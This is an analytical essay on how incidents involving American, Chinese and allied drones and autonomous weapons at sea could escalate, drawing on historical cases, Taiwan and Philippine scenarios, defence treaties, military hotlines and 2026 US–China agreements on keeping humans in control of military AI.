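On September 8, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had captured a Dive-LD, an American underwater drone that is about 5.8 metres long and costs about $2.5 million. A Pentagon spokesperson replied that an older-model drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier and carried no sensitive data, according to Military Times' *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The United States announced no retaliation.

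That same day the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in response to attacks on its crewed warships (Toropin, *U.S. strikes Iranian tankers after more attempted missile attacks on Navy warship*, 2026). The difference in response fits Lin-Greenberg's theory, but firing missiles at a warship is also much more serious than collecting a broken drone.

Six days later, US forces did use deadly force over a drone. They opened fire on and destroyed two small Iranian boats that tried to take a Saildrone, an uncrewed American boat about eight metres long that monitors shipping, Associated Press (2026) reported. Xinhua's *2 fishing boats targeted in drone attack off Iran's southern coast* (2026) reported that Iranian media had described a drone attack on two fishing boats that night that left fishermen missing. The two accounts very probably describe the same event.

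The Saildrone itself does not explain the decision to fire. The US military has long said that the boats use commercially available technology that is not sensitive. In September 2022 an Iranian warship seized two of them in the Red Sea. The US Navy intercepted the ship, and Iran returned the boats the next day, according to Seapower's *5th Fleet Ships Free Saildrone USVs from Iranian Navy Ship*. The 2026 incident involved the same type of boat and the same two countries, but by then they had been at war for six months and Iran had just shown off a captured American drone.

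An incident with an uncrewed boat therefore stays small only if the owner is willing to lose the boat. If a Chinese crew near the shoal tried to haul the patrol boat aboard, as Chinese sailors did with the glider in 2016, an American commander with orders to protect it might kill them, and the dispute would then be about their deaths. In peacetime the commander would very probably protest instead. The commander would be more tempted to fire in a crisis over Taiwan, or if the boat carried missiles or software that Washington badly wanted to keep from China.

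Captains also now have less reason to assume that a drone boat is harmless. The boat that found the Apache's crew in June was a Saronic Corsair. In July US forces sent several Corsairs to blow up part of an Iranian naval base, the first American use of attack drones at sea, according to CBS News' *U.S. uses sea drones in combat for first time*. A Chinese captain who saw a Corsair approaching could not tell from its shape whether it had come to watch the ship or to blow it up, and might fire before finding out.

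### How often governments have replied with force

The table lists the main cases. It includes only deaths in the incident itself and describes how the government whose craft was lost or threatened responded. For the 2001 collision, it describes the actions of both governments.

| Date | Incident | Crew aboard | Deaths | Response | Time to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1964 | China shoots down US drone | No | 0 | US feigns ignorance | No open dispute |
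| Apr 1969 | North Korea shoots down US EC-121 | Yes | 31 | Flights paused, then resumed with more protection | None agreed |
| Feb 1970 | US drone comes down on Hainan | No | 0 | None | No open dispute |
| Apr 2001 | US EP-3 and Chinese fighter collide | Yes | 1 | China holds US crew; US sends letter of regret | 11 days |
| Oct 2015 | Turkey shoots down apparent Russian drone | No | 0 | Russia denies owning it | No open dispute |
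| Nov 2015 | Turkey shoots down Russian jet | Yes | 2 | Sanctions; air strikes in Syria | 7 months |
| Dec 2016 | China seizes US underwater glider | No | 0 | Protest | 5 days |
| Feb 2018 | Syria shoots down Israeli F-16 | Yes | 0 | Air strikes on Syria | About a day |
| Jun 2019 | Iran shoots down US RQ-4 | No | 0 | Strike cancelled; sanctions | None agreed |
| Sep 2022 | Iran seizes two US Saildrones | No | 0 | US Navy intercepts Iranian ship | 1 day |
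| Feb 2023 | US shoots down Chinese balloon | No | 0 | Protest | About 4 months |
| Mar 2023 | Russian fighter hits US MQ-9 | No | 0 | Protest; flights continue | None agreed |
| May 2026 | Iran shoots down US MQ-1 | No | 0 | Air strikes on Iran | Under 3 weeks, to ceasefire extension |
| Jun 2026 | Iranian drone hits US Apache | Yes | 0 | Air strikes on Iran | Under 2 weeks, to ceasefire extension |
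| Sep 2026 | Iran takes US Dive-LD | No | 0 | None announced | None agreed |
| Sep 2026 | Iranians try to take US Saildrone | No | Several missing | US destroys two boats | None agreed |

Leaving aside the 2026 war, governments lost uncrewed craft in eight of these cases, and none responded by attacking the country responsible. One of the four crewed losses was followed by such an attack, when Israel struck Syria, which it had already been bombing for years. Twelve cases are too few to establish that losing a crewed craft makes an armed response more likely. If the one attack had been equally likely to follow any of the twelve losses, there would have been a one-in-three chance of it following a crewed loss.

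Eight cases are also too few to settle the rate used in the earlier illustration, in which governments answered 2 percent of uncrewed incidents with force. If the true rate were 10 percent, there would still be a 43 percent chance of eight losses in a row without an armed reply. At 30 percent, the chance would be about one in 17. The cases therefore make a very high rate unlikely, but 2 percent and 10 percent both remain plausible. If the illustration's other figures stayed the same, moving from 2 to 10 percent would raise the risk from one exchange every 100 years to one every 20.

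The wartime cases suggest that a single rate is misleading. Within four months, American forces struck Iran after losing one drone and killed or injured people to keep another. A US–China crisis would resemble these conditions more than the quiet years in which China returned the glider.

### Cases missing from the record

Nobody knows how many incidents both governments have kept quiet about. Keeping quiet is easier when no pilot has been imprisoned or killed. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit planned between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1960 would very likely have gone ahead if the American U-2 shot down by the Soviets that year had been a drone, because neither side would have said anything in public. If most hidden incidents ended calmly, the public record makes armed responses look more common than they are.

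Other reports cannot be classified. On September 6, 2026, Iran said it had targeted an uncrewed American vessel near the Strait of Hormuz, but the US military did not immediately confirm this, according to NPR's *U.S. and Iran trade attacks on ships as fighting flares up again* (2026). Shafaq News' *Drone hits Iranian fishing boats near Qeshm* describes a later attack that injured two fishermen and left two missing, but does not identify the attacker.

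Governments may also seem restrained because they use drones mainly for work that isn't worth fighting over, though some drone missions have been politically sensitive. During a pause in the bombing of North Vietnam that began in December 1965, President Johnson stopped raids by crewed aircraft to show he was serious about peace and encourage talks, but the military kept sending reconnaissance drones over the north and lost 16 of them, according to Hush-Kit's *Drone War Vietnam* (2021).

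Lin-Greenberg's book argues that drones make clashes more frequent but each one milder. Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg never assesses how these two effects together change total violence. The book's systematic case studies also stop in May 2022, before the balloon, the Black Sea collision and the war with Iran. Lin-Greenberg concedes that drones can narrow the range of settlements rivals would accept, because cheaper fighting gives each of them less reason to compromise. A count of individual shootdowns would not capture that effect.

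There is almost no public case of an autonomous craft killing a rival power's personnel, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The Shahed that hit the Apache came close, but the crew lived, and a Shahed normally flies to coordinates a person has chosen. Lin-Greenberg told Dizikes that it remains an open question what will happen as drones become more autonomous. The 1962 shootdown of Major Anderson's U-2 over Cuba is still a better precedent for an autonomous boat killing thirty sailors by mistake than the loss of any drone since.

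## Why a regional conflict is the likelier setting

If an incident leads to fighting between the United States and China, it will probably begin as a clash between China and a neighbor such as Taiwan, the Philippines or Japan. Crews from these places are often in disputed waters to do something that China wants to stop. A US destroyer can sail past a reef and leave, but a Philippine boat carrying food to marines stationed there has to reach them.

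The US Navy also goes to these places less often than its allies do. *US warships sail in vicinity of disputed shoal where Chinese ships collided* (Lendon, 2025) cites a database that lists five US "freedom of navigation" operations in the South China Sea in 2023 and two in 2024. These voyages challenge what Washington regards as excessive claims to the sea. China's coast guard has kept ships near Scarborough Shoal almost constantly since 2012, and Filipino fishermen and patrols meet them there. American pilots meet Chinese fighters far more often than the Navy makes these voyages, but usually neither pilot is trying to get past the other.

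CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) predicts that a US–China incident would most likely happen near China, in an area Beijing claims, and that the two governments would disagree about who caused it. Beijing would believe the Americans had intruded, while Washington would see a challenge to freedom of navigation. If an ally were involved, a third government would have its own account of what happened and would also be under pressure to respond.

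China usually pressures its neighbours without opening fire. Its ships ram Philippine boats and spray them with water cannon. In July 2026 the Philippines accused a Chinese coastguard crew member of hitting a Filipino serviceman on the head with a wooden baton, according to Anadolu's *Philippines accuses Chinese Coast Guard of hitting, wounding serviceman in disputed waters* (2026). These tactics give Washington no clear reason to intervene, so each encounter is probably less likely to lead to war. But encounters are frequent, and each time Chinese crews have to judge correctly how much their neighbours will tolerate.

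The United States also doesn't control when its partners shoot. A president can order American crews to hold fire, but can't give that order to Taiwanese or Japanese forces. Taiwan and Japan are buying their own drones and writing their own rules for shooting down China's.

### Who would have to fire first in a quarantine of Taiwan

*The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a blockade as China's most likely strategy against Taiwan. China might begin with a quarantine, in which its coast guard controls shipping and calls this law enforcement. In a full blockade, the Chinese navy would close the ports by force, which is normally an act of war.

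Beijing would probably announce stricter customs inspections for ships bound for Taiwan. Chinese coastguard vessels would then take up positions near the main ports of Taipei, Taichung and Kaohsiung, and fishing boats from China's maritime militia would crowd the approaches. Chinese destroyers would wait east of the island to deter intervention. Nobody would have to shoot at this stage, but Chinese, Taiwanese and American drones would probably all be watching the same few harbours.

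Chinese officers would next try to board a merchant ship. If its captain cooperated, China would have shown, without firing a shot, that it controlled the traffic. If the captain refused, China would have to block the ship, fire on it or let it go.

Taiwan could make this harder by sending coastguard cutters to escort the ship. But if Chinese vessels sat across the harbour entrance, the cutters would have to force their way through or turn back. Each government would try to make the other choose between using force and giving way.

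China could do this cheaply with drones, flying them low over the escorts so that Taiwan had to tolerate them or shoot. Taiwan has done both. In August 2022 its soldiers on the Kinmen islands, just off the Chinese coast, threw stones at a civilian drone from the mainland. On September 1 they shot one down, and China did not retaliate. The next month Taiwan's defence minister said it would treat the entry of Chinese military aircraft into its airspace as a first strike, citing drones as a reason for the change. A Chinese commander who remembered only the shootdown might expect Taiwan's next response to be equally harmless.

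American and Chinese ships would confront each other directly only if the United States started escorting merchant ships too. China would then have to use force against an American warship or let the convoy through. The Belfer Center expects that Chinese forces would also be jamming communications around the island by this time, so some drones would have lost contact with their operators. The militia boats would make it hard for both people and software to tell a military vessel from a fishing boat.

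If the quarantine failed, China could escalate to live-fire exercises and eventually an invasion. The United States would have less warning than usual, because much of the Chinese fleet would already be at sea. American commanders would have reason to move their drones closer during the quarantine, even if nobody had died yet.

### Would Washington let machines shoot?

According to the Belfer Center, a US president would be unlikely to authorise fully autonomous weapons in a blockade. The weapons would add little, since crewed and remotely piloted craft can already watch Chinese ships and escort merchant ones. Programming them to be neither too aggressive nor too passive would also be difficult. If each government was trying to make the other back down without a war, its leaders would want to decide for themselves when to use force.

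Autonomous weapons would also make a poor tripwire. Suppose Washington announced that its autonomous boats would fire on any Chinese ship that entered Taiwan's waters. It would struggle to prove that it had given the boats this authority, so Chinese captains might advance gradually to test the threat. This would soon expose a bluff and make the threat worthless, but if the threat was real, a captain might not find out until the boats fired.

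These arguments are persuasive, and they fit the caution players showed in the Stanford and Hoover wargames. But the Belfer Center makes an exception for "advanced smart mines", which it thinks commanders might still use. The American company General Dynamics is developing one called Hammerhead, which can analyse the signatures of nearby vessels, identify a hostile one and launch a homing torpedo at it. Mines fall outside Directive 3000.09, but a Hammerhead would select its own target, usually a vessel with a crew. A mine that sank a Chinese submarine could kill dozens of sailors. If Washington announced the minefield in advance, Chinese captains could at least avoid it.

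The Diplomat's *The Drone Swarm Paradox in the Taiwan Strait* (2025) is more pessimistic, partly because it covers Taiwan's possible actions in more detail. Taiwan would want to disperse and activate its drones early in a crisis, before Chinese missiles could destroy them. Beijing could not easily tell this from preparation for an attack, and might strike first. The article also suggests that China could be tempted to attack before Taiwan's drone force reached full strength, which the article expected in about 2025 or 2026. China has not done so, but two years without an attack is only weak evidence against the idea.

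The same article argues that cheap drones are much less useful at sea than on land, because distances are longer and sinking a ship takes a larger warhead. Ukraine, for example, used two anti-ship missiles to sink the Russian cruiser Moskva. But if Taiwan's drones are so limited, China has little reason to hurry. The two arguments are consistent only if Chinese planners overestimate the drones, which they might do if they prepare for the worst case.

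The Belfer Center mainly predicts American decisions, while The Diplomat mainly warns about Taiwanese and Chinese ones, so both could be right. An American president might keep every weapon under close control, and Taiwan's dispersal of its drones could still alarm Beijing.

The Belfer Center's scenario for Kinmen suggests how the United States could be drawn into a conflict unintentionally. Chinese marines try to seize the island, which is less than four kilometres from the mainland. To avoid open fighting between American and Chinese personnel, the United States and Taiwan both send small drones to help the defenders, and Taiwanese commanders order the armed ones to attack. No American has to choose a target, but American drones, some of which American forces may have launched, are killing Chinese marines. Beijing might consider the United States a party to the fighting even if Washington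 does not.

### Collisions near Philippine shoals

On August 11, 2025, a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coastguard ship collided while chasing a Philippine coastguard vessel near Scarborough Shoal. The collision crushed the Chinese coastguard ship's bow. Two days later, the American destroyer USS Higgins sailed near the shoal in the first US freedom-of-navigation operation there in more than six years.

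China said it had driven the Higgins away, and the US Navy called the claim false. On the same day, a Chinese fighter followed a Philippine coastguard plane for over 20 minutes and passed about 60 metres above it, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Asserts Freedom of Navigation as Tensions Remain High* (2025). The Navy may have planned the voyage before the collision, but it still sent a warship close to the shoal when tensions there were probably high.

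Events at Sabina Shoal, about 150 kilometres from the Philippine province of Palawan, moved more slowly. On September 18, 2026, a Chinese coast guard ship rammed a Philippine fisheries vessel that was bringing fuel to fishermen, according to the Philippine coast guard (*After Diplomatic Dustup, China Coast Guard Rams a Philippine Patrol Vessel*, The Maritime Executive, 2026). China blamed the Philippine vessel. On October 20, the USS Charleston, a crewed American warship, passed the shoal.

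China protested and sent forces to follow the Charleston. ABC Color's *China denuncia entrada de buque militar de EE.UU. en aguas disputadas* (2026) notes that this time the Chinese military did not mention expelling the American ship. No shots, collision or casualties were reported. An American warship had again arrived after a confrontation between China and the Philippines, but the Chinese and American navies treated each other more carefully than the Chinese coast guard had treated the fisheries vessel.

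Countries are now bringing uncrewed craft into these disputes. In June 2026 the United States announced that it was giving the Philippine Navy four Tritons, solar-powered drones that can patrol on the surface for 30 days or stay underwater for ten. Chavez (2026), in *Philippines deploys US-made Triton naval drones in its western waters*, reports that the navy will use them to watch undersea cables and look for Chinese vessels. The two allies had agreed in February to work towards sending more American uncrewed systems and missiles to the Philippines.

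Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *US provides Philippines with four autonomous surveillance vehicles* (2026) said the Tritons would increase the risk of unintended escalation. One analyst, Song Zhongping, thought the Americans would probably keep remote control of the drones and collect their data. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and Song offered no evidence, but a Chinese captain might well believe him. CNAS points out that navies can't readily verify who owns or controls an uncrewed craft. China could therefore sink a Philippine drone because it thought the drone was American, or seize an American one because it expected only Manila to complain.

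China has also brought machines. In May 2026 the Philippine coast guard accused four Chinese ships of illegal research in Philippine waters and threatened to send boats and aircraft to drive them away. One was a mothership built to control more than 50 drones at once, according to *Philippines Accuses China of Conducting Illegal Marine Research* (Lopez, 2026). Later that month China placed a floating platform with an antenna at Scarborough Shoal. Manila protested, and China removed it in June. Because the platform carried no crew, the Philippines could demand its removal and China could take it away without endangering or abandoning anyone.

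### Does sinking a drone count as an armed attack?

If China sank a Philippine Triton, the United States might have to decide whether its treaty with the Philippines applied. The *Mutual Defense Treaty* (1951) commits each country to "act to meet the common dangers" if there is an armed attack on the other in the Pacific, including on its "armed forces, public vessels or aircraft". The treaty does not require a vessel to have a crew, so a drone boat that belongs to the Philippine Navy very probably qualifies. A private company's boat, like the one that filmed a Chinese destroyer in June 2026, is a harder case.

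Some critics reject the American view that drones at sea can have the same legal status as warships. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, from the Chinese research group SCSPI, calls that view an attempt to make international law unilaterally. The objection has some force, because the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its commander and crew. But it is less relevant to the US treaty with the Philippines, which refers to "public vessels", a broader term than "warships".

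The two defence departments clarified the promise in *The United States and the Republic of the Philippines Bilateral Defense Guidelines* (2023), which confirm that it covers both countries' coast guards and applies anywhere in the South China Sea. The guidelines do not mention uncrewed vessels and create no legal obligations. RANE observed in *Clarified U.S. Defense Commitments Rock the Boat in the South China Sea* (2023) that they also leave open what counts as an armed attack. The two governments agreed only to consult closely about whether one had occurred.

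*Life, Liberty, and Property* (Stamper, 2021), an article by a US Navy lawyer, covers that question in the most detail. The International Court of Justice has held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks that justify self-defence. The United States has long rejected this distinction and holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence. In January 2020 it told the UN Security Council that Iran's destruction of an American surveillance drone in June 2019 had been an armed attack.

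Few other governments have endorsed this position. Stamper found that traditional US allies had said nothing about whether a state may use force to defend an uncrewed craft. A UN investigator called the American description of the Iranian shootdown "questionable". Stamper argues that destroying a drone can sometimes be an armed attack, but that the rules on necessity and proportionality should still limit the response. Diplomacy or compensation would usually be enough for one lost drone. Repeated losses, or the loss of a craft essential to a mission, would make a stronger case for using force.

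Under the American reading of the treaty, then, China's sinking of a Triton could be an armed attack. But in peacetime Washington would very probably not fight over it. In October 2025, Chinese ships rammed a crewed Philippine vessel near Thitu Island and used water cannon. According to Manila Bulletin's *US reaffirms defense support for PH after sea clash with China* (2025), the United States condemned the incident and repeated that the treaty covers public vessels. It did not call the incident an armed attack, and it would be odd for it to react more strongly to the loss of an uncrewed boat.

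The treaty also lets each government choose its response. Each acts "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which could mean sanctions, an escort or an air strike. *Nothing burger U.S. obligation to defend the Philippines*, by the Philippine news organisation VERA Files, calls the American position deliberately ambiguous. The ambiguity allows a president to stay out of a conflict, but it also means that a Chinese captain can't know which incident would lead the United States to intervene.

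Deaths would make it much harder for the United States to stay out. In May 2024 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., said that the wilful killing of a Filipino citizen would be very close to an act of war. It would be hard to establish whether a killing by an autonomous weapon was wilful. If the automatic gun on a Chinese ship killed a Filipino sailor, Beijing could say that nobody had intended it, and Manila could reply that somebody had decided to switch the gun on.

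### Chinese drones and Japanese pilots

Japan regularly sends fighters to identify Chinese drones near its south-western islands. Some of the drones have flown near the disputed Senkaku islands. Others fly between Taiwan and Yonaguni, a Japanese island about 110 kilometres from Taiwan, so a quarantine of Taiwan could quickly bring more drones close to Japanese forces.

After a Chinese drone approached the Senkakus in September 2013, Japan considered shooting down drones that entered its airspace and ignored warnings. China's defence ministry replied that doing so would be "an act of war" and that China would strike back. The threat may have been a bluff, and Japan does not appear to have tested it. Still, it suggests that a country might go to war over a drone, because governments sometimes have reasons to say in advance that they would.

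Japan has since loosened its rules for firing on uncrewed aircraft. Its pilots could normally fire on an intruding aircraft only in self-defence or a comparable emergency. In February 2023, while the United States was dealing with the Chinese balloon, Japan's defence ministry allowed them to fire on intruding balloons and drones to protect people on the ground or keep air routes safe, even if these were not attacking anyone.

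Japan's looser rules for drones make sense, because they let it deal with a dangerous drone while remaining stricter about aircraft with people aboard. But over the Senkakus, Japan and China would each claim that the drone had been in their own airspace, so Japan could follow its rules and still commit what China has called an act of war.

The defence clause in the American treaty with Japan covers an armed attack "in the territories under the administration of Japan", which successive US administrations have said include the Senkakus. Unlike the Philippine treaty, it makes no promise about ships and aircraft elsewhere in the Pacific. If China shot down a Japanese drone over the islands, Japan would have a fairly strong claim to American help. Its claim would be weaker if the drone had been over the open sea, and weaker still if Japan had fired first.

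### Kashmir and Poland in 2025

Two crises in 2025 show how governments have contained conflicts that involved drones. On April 22, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and attacked targets there on May 7. Over the next few days, the two nuclear powers used drones against each other on a large scale for the first time.

India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops, successors to the Harpy. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate. By May 10 they were attacking each other's air bases with missiles, and they agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon after senior officers spoke by phone. The United States had pressed both sides to stop, although India denies that American mediation produced the agreement.

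This conflict began with the killings at Pahalgam and India's decision to retaliate, not with drones. Drones also did not keep the fighting at a low level, and missile attacks on air bases followed within days. But the two countries stopped fighting after four days, despite deaths on both sides and the loss of crewed aircraft.

A great power can also supply weapons that kill a rival's forces without having to join the war. Pakistan fought with Chinese-made fighters armed with Chinese missiles, and US officials said these had shot down at least one Indian jet. China did not enter the war, even though it keeps troops along its own disputed border with India.

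On the night of September 9, 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down several, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Many of the drones seem to have been decoys without explosives, and nobody died.

Even so, the allies disagreed about what had happened. Belarus said that jamming had sent the drones off course, and President Trump said it could have been a mistake. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it wasn't. The governments did not have to settle this before responding. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty instead of invoking Article 5, the promise of collective defence, and the alliance sent more aircraft to its eastern border.

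Article III of the Philippine treaty similarly provides for consultation when either country thinks an armed attack threatens it. The Philippines could request consultations to show that it took the loss of a drone seriously without asking the United States to fight. But Poland might not have remained restrained if a drone had hit an apartment building, and the disagreement about Russia's intentions would then have mattered far more.

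### How the United States and China could be drawn in

Suppose a Chinese coastguard ship sinks a Philippine drone near Sabina Shoal. The table shows one way this could lead American and Chinese forces to exchange fire directly, and how somebody could stop it at each step.

| Step | Who decides | How it could stop there |
|---|---|---|
| China sinks the drone | Chinese captain | Manila protests or asks for consultations |
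| A Philippine crew tries to recover the wreck, and Chinese gunfire kills two sailors | Chinese captain, or an automatic gun | Beijing apologises and its ships pull back |
| A Philippine warship fires back | Philippine captain or president | Manila withdraws its ships and asks for help |
| US warships escort the next Philippine boats | US president | Washington sends supplies or imposes sanctions instead |
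| Chinese ships block the convoy | Chinese leaders | China lets it pass and says it monitored the ships |
| An American or Chinese ship fires on the other | Captain, or an automatic weapon | Both governments order their ships to separate |

The American decision to send an escort is probably the most important one. A president would make it, normally with hours or days to decide, and would not leave it to a machine. Autonomous weapons are more likely to matter before that decision, by killing the Philippine sailors, or after it, by firing when the American and Chinese ships meet.

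The president might have less time to decide if American forces were already there. US ships could be exercising with the Philippine Navy when the shooting started, and their captains could defend their ships without waiting for Washington. An attack on one of these ships would also be an attack on the United States, so nobody would need to debate whether the treaty applied.

Chinese leaders could avoid a fight too, most easily by just following an American ship and protesting its voyage, as they did with the Charleston. That would be harder after the Chinese public had seen dead Chinese sailors. Allies can also refuse to take part. Tordesillas (2023), in *Can the U.S. invoke MDT if its vessel is attacked*, reports that Antonio Carpio, a retired Philippine Supreme Court justice, thinks Washington could not invoke the Mutual Defense Treaty if China attacked an American ship helping Taiwan.

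Escalation becomes harder to stop once the main fleets are within range of each other. CNAS argues that missile warfare at sea strongly favours whichever navy attacks effectively first, and that a surprise attack can turn the smaller fleet into the larger one within minutes. Chinese planning also emphasises sudden attacks on bases and command centres. If both navies had gathered near the Philippines, waiting would look especially dangerous to a captain who misread a drone's approach.

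The regional route has more steps than a direct incident, so each clash with an ally should be less likely to end in a US–China war. But these clashes are much more common. Suppose China has 30 incidents a year with its neighbours, and an ally fires back in 0.5 percent of them, or about once every seven years. If American forces then join the fighting in one case in five, and governments fail to contain one in five of those fights, there would be 0.006 uncontained fights a year.

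In the earlier illustration, direct incidents between crewed US and Chinese craft led to 0.005 exchanges a year. Each regional incident is 25 times less likely than a direct one to end in such an exchange, but there are enough of them that their combined risk is slightly higher. These figures are also guesses, and modest changes to them would reverse the result. A stronger reason to think the regional route likelier is that a clash between China and a US ally can bring American ships to the same waters, which makes a direct incident more likely too.

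Uncrewed craft could make some of these steps safer. CNAS describes them as a possible "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a way to act without putting a crew at risk. A president could send a drone boat with the Philippine convoy instead of a destroyer, and if China sank it, both governments could still stop escalating. But the Filipino sailors in the convoy would remain in danger, and a boat that China could sink with few consequences might do little to protect them.

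## Hotlines, agreements and other means of stopping an exchange

Suppose the patrol boat near the shoal has fired at the Chinese destroyer and the destroyer has fired back. The fighting will end there only if somebody at sea holds fire or the two governments talk before ordering anything more. The United States and China have had official channels for such talks since 1998, and in the autumn of 2026 they were adding new ones. But Chinese officials have sometimes refused to take calls just after an incident, and most written rules for encounters at sea don't cover uncrewed craft.

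### Calls that went unanswered

The US and Chinese presidents have had a direct telephone link since 1998, and their defence ministries have had one since 2008. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, also from 1998, brings officers together to review recent encounters and discuss safety. It may improve how captains behave in later encounters, but nobody would convene a meeting under it during an exchange of fire.

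The leaders' link and the maritime talks were about three years old when the American EP-3 and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, but neither led to a quick conversation. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials, although he was a retired admiral who had commanded all US forces in the Pacific. American diplomats first saw the crew on the third day.

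China has also closed channels on purpose, suspending both the maritime talks and the military hotline after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore the hotline, but their militaries have rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises reporting by the *South China Morning Post*. The maritime talks resumed in April 2024, and officers have met twice a year since (UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*).

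The balloon shootdown of February 2023 fell within that gap, and Chinese officials refused to take American calls about it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University cites this refusal as a reason to doubt the hotline. She also thinks delay is built into the Chinese system, because nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes her as saying that this "may take days if not longer". CNAS says Beijing seems to treat military links as a reward for good American behaviour, whereas Washington considers them most useful when relations are at their worst.

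The lack of communication has not yet led to a war. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts in the two years to October 2023, and the channels were closed for over half of that time. Pilots and captains held their fire without help from a hotline, so the two governments never had to contain an exchange. Hotlines have been slow in ordinary disputes, but it is unknown whether Chinese leaders would answer faster if sailors were dying.

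Contacts between the two militaries were much better by late 2026. At the end of August, Admiral Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers Taiwan and the waters towards Japan. It was the first contact at that level in two years. A working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3, and the maritime talks took place in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

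The two militaries have also promised a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. China announced in September that they would conclude it "as soon as possible", but the White House left it off its list of summit results. *United Daily News*, a Taiwanese newspaper, noted that the Chinese announcement did not specify whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for the old one or define which events should prompt a call. In the paper's view, the harder test would be whether commanders had permission to use whatever the memorandum set up. The talks then slowed because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the document should cover, according to Kommersant's Russian-language summary of *South China Morning Post* reporting from mid-November. The two sides do not appear to have signed it yet.

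### Rules written for ships with crews

In 2014 the Chinese and American navies joined other Pacific navies in adopting the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The two countries' defence ministries also signed rules of behaviour for encounters at sea that year, and added a section on aircraft in 2015. Under these rules, captains keep a safe distance, use agreed radio signals and avoid provocations such as aiming weapons at another ship.

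Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer who also wrote the CNAS study of uncrewed craft, finds in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the definitions in the 2014 memorandum and the naval code appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum discourages captains from shining a light at another ship's bridge or a laser at its sailors, but not from blinding a drone boat's cameras or jamming its control link, the acts most likely to make an armed boat behave unpredictably.

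The memorandum bars each side from boarding or salvaging the other's military vessels without consent. That rule would be useful at the shoal, but it is unclear whether it applies to a boat with no crew. An uncrewed boat may also lack equipment for the usual radio frequencies, which would make the memorandum's radio procedures hard to follow. The general rules for preventing collisions need revision too. In early 2024 the UN's shipping agency was aiming for a binding update on autonomous ships in 2028.

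Shugart illustrates the gap with the American drone that Russian fighters brought down over the Black Sea in 2023. If the drone had carried a crew, the fighters' manoeuvres would have violated a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. A better-worded agreement might not have saved the drone, though, since the Russian pilots seem to have harassed it on purpose.

Captains also break rules that plainly apply to them. CNAS credits the 1972 agreement with making collisions between the American and Soviet navies rarer and less severe, but Soviet warships were still deliberately bumping American ones in the 1980s. In 2018 and 2023, Chinese warships came dangerously close to American ships despite the 2014 memorandum.

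A larger gap is that the 2014 documents cover navies and air forces but not coastguards or fishing militias. In a clash near Sabina Shoal, the Chinese ship would probably belong to the coastguard and the other vessel to the Philippines, so the memorandum between Washington and Beijing would apply to neither.

### What the leaders have promised

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the wording of the White House summary. That commitment doesn't cover a conventional missile on a patrol boat. It would matter only much later, if a clash at sea grew into a war and one government began to fear for its nuclear forces.

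Trump and Xi went further on AI at their Washington summit in September 2026. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese list of results, carried by China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses nearly the same wording, with "AI" in place of "SI". Neither government has defined what counts as an incident.

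Most of the people quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* were thinking about software rather than ships. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent that had broken into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, mentioned an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A missile fired from a drone boat might count as an AI incident, a military crisis or both, so an American officer who has to explain the deaths of Chinese sailors should know in advance which hotline to use.

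The United States and China were still establishing the SI channel in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Once the channel is running, secrecy could limit its use, because explaining a malfunction means telling a rival something about how the system works. Trump told reporters after the September summit that he was "not looking to open it up", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension if the two governments find a way to protect sensitive information.

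Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let SI be "autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". China's public account is vaguer. Its state news agency reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the meeting contains the agreement Bessent described.

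Bessent's sentences differ slightly in what they cover. "Any military decisions" would include the automatic gun on a warship, which neither navy is likely to give up, while "major" would exclude it. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* points out that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough. On a loose reading, an admiral's approval of a month of patrols would count as human involvement in everything the boats do that month.

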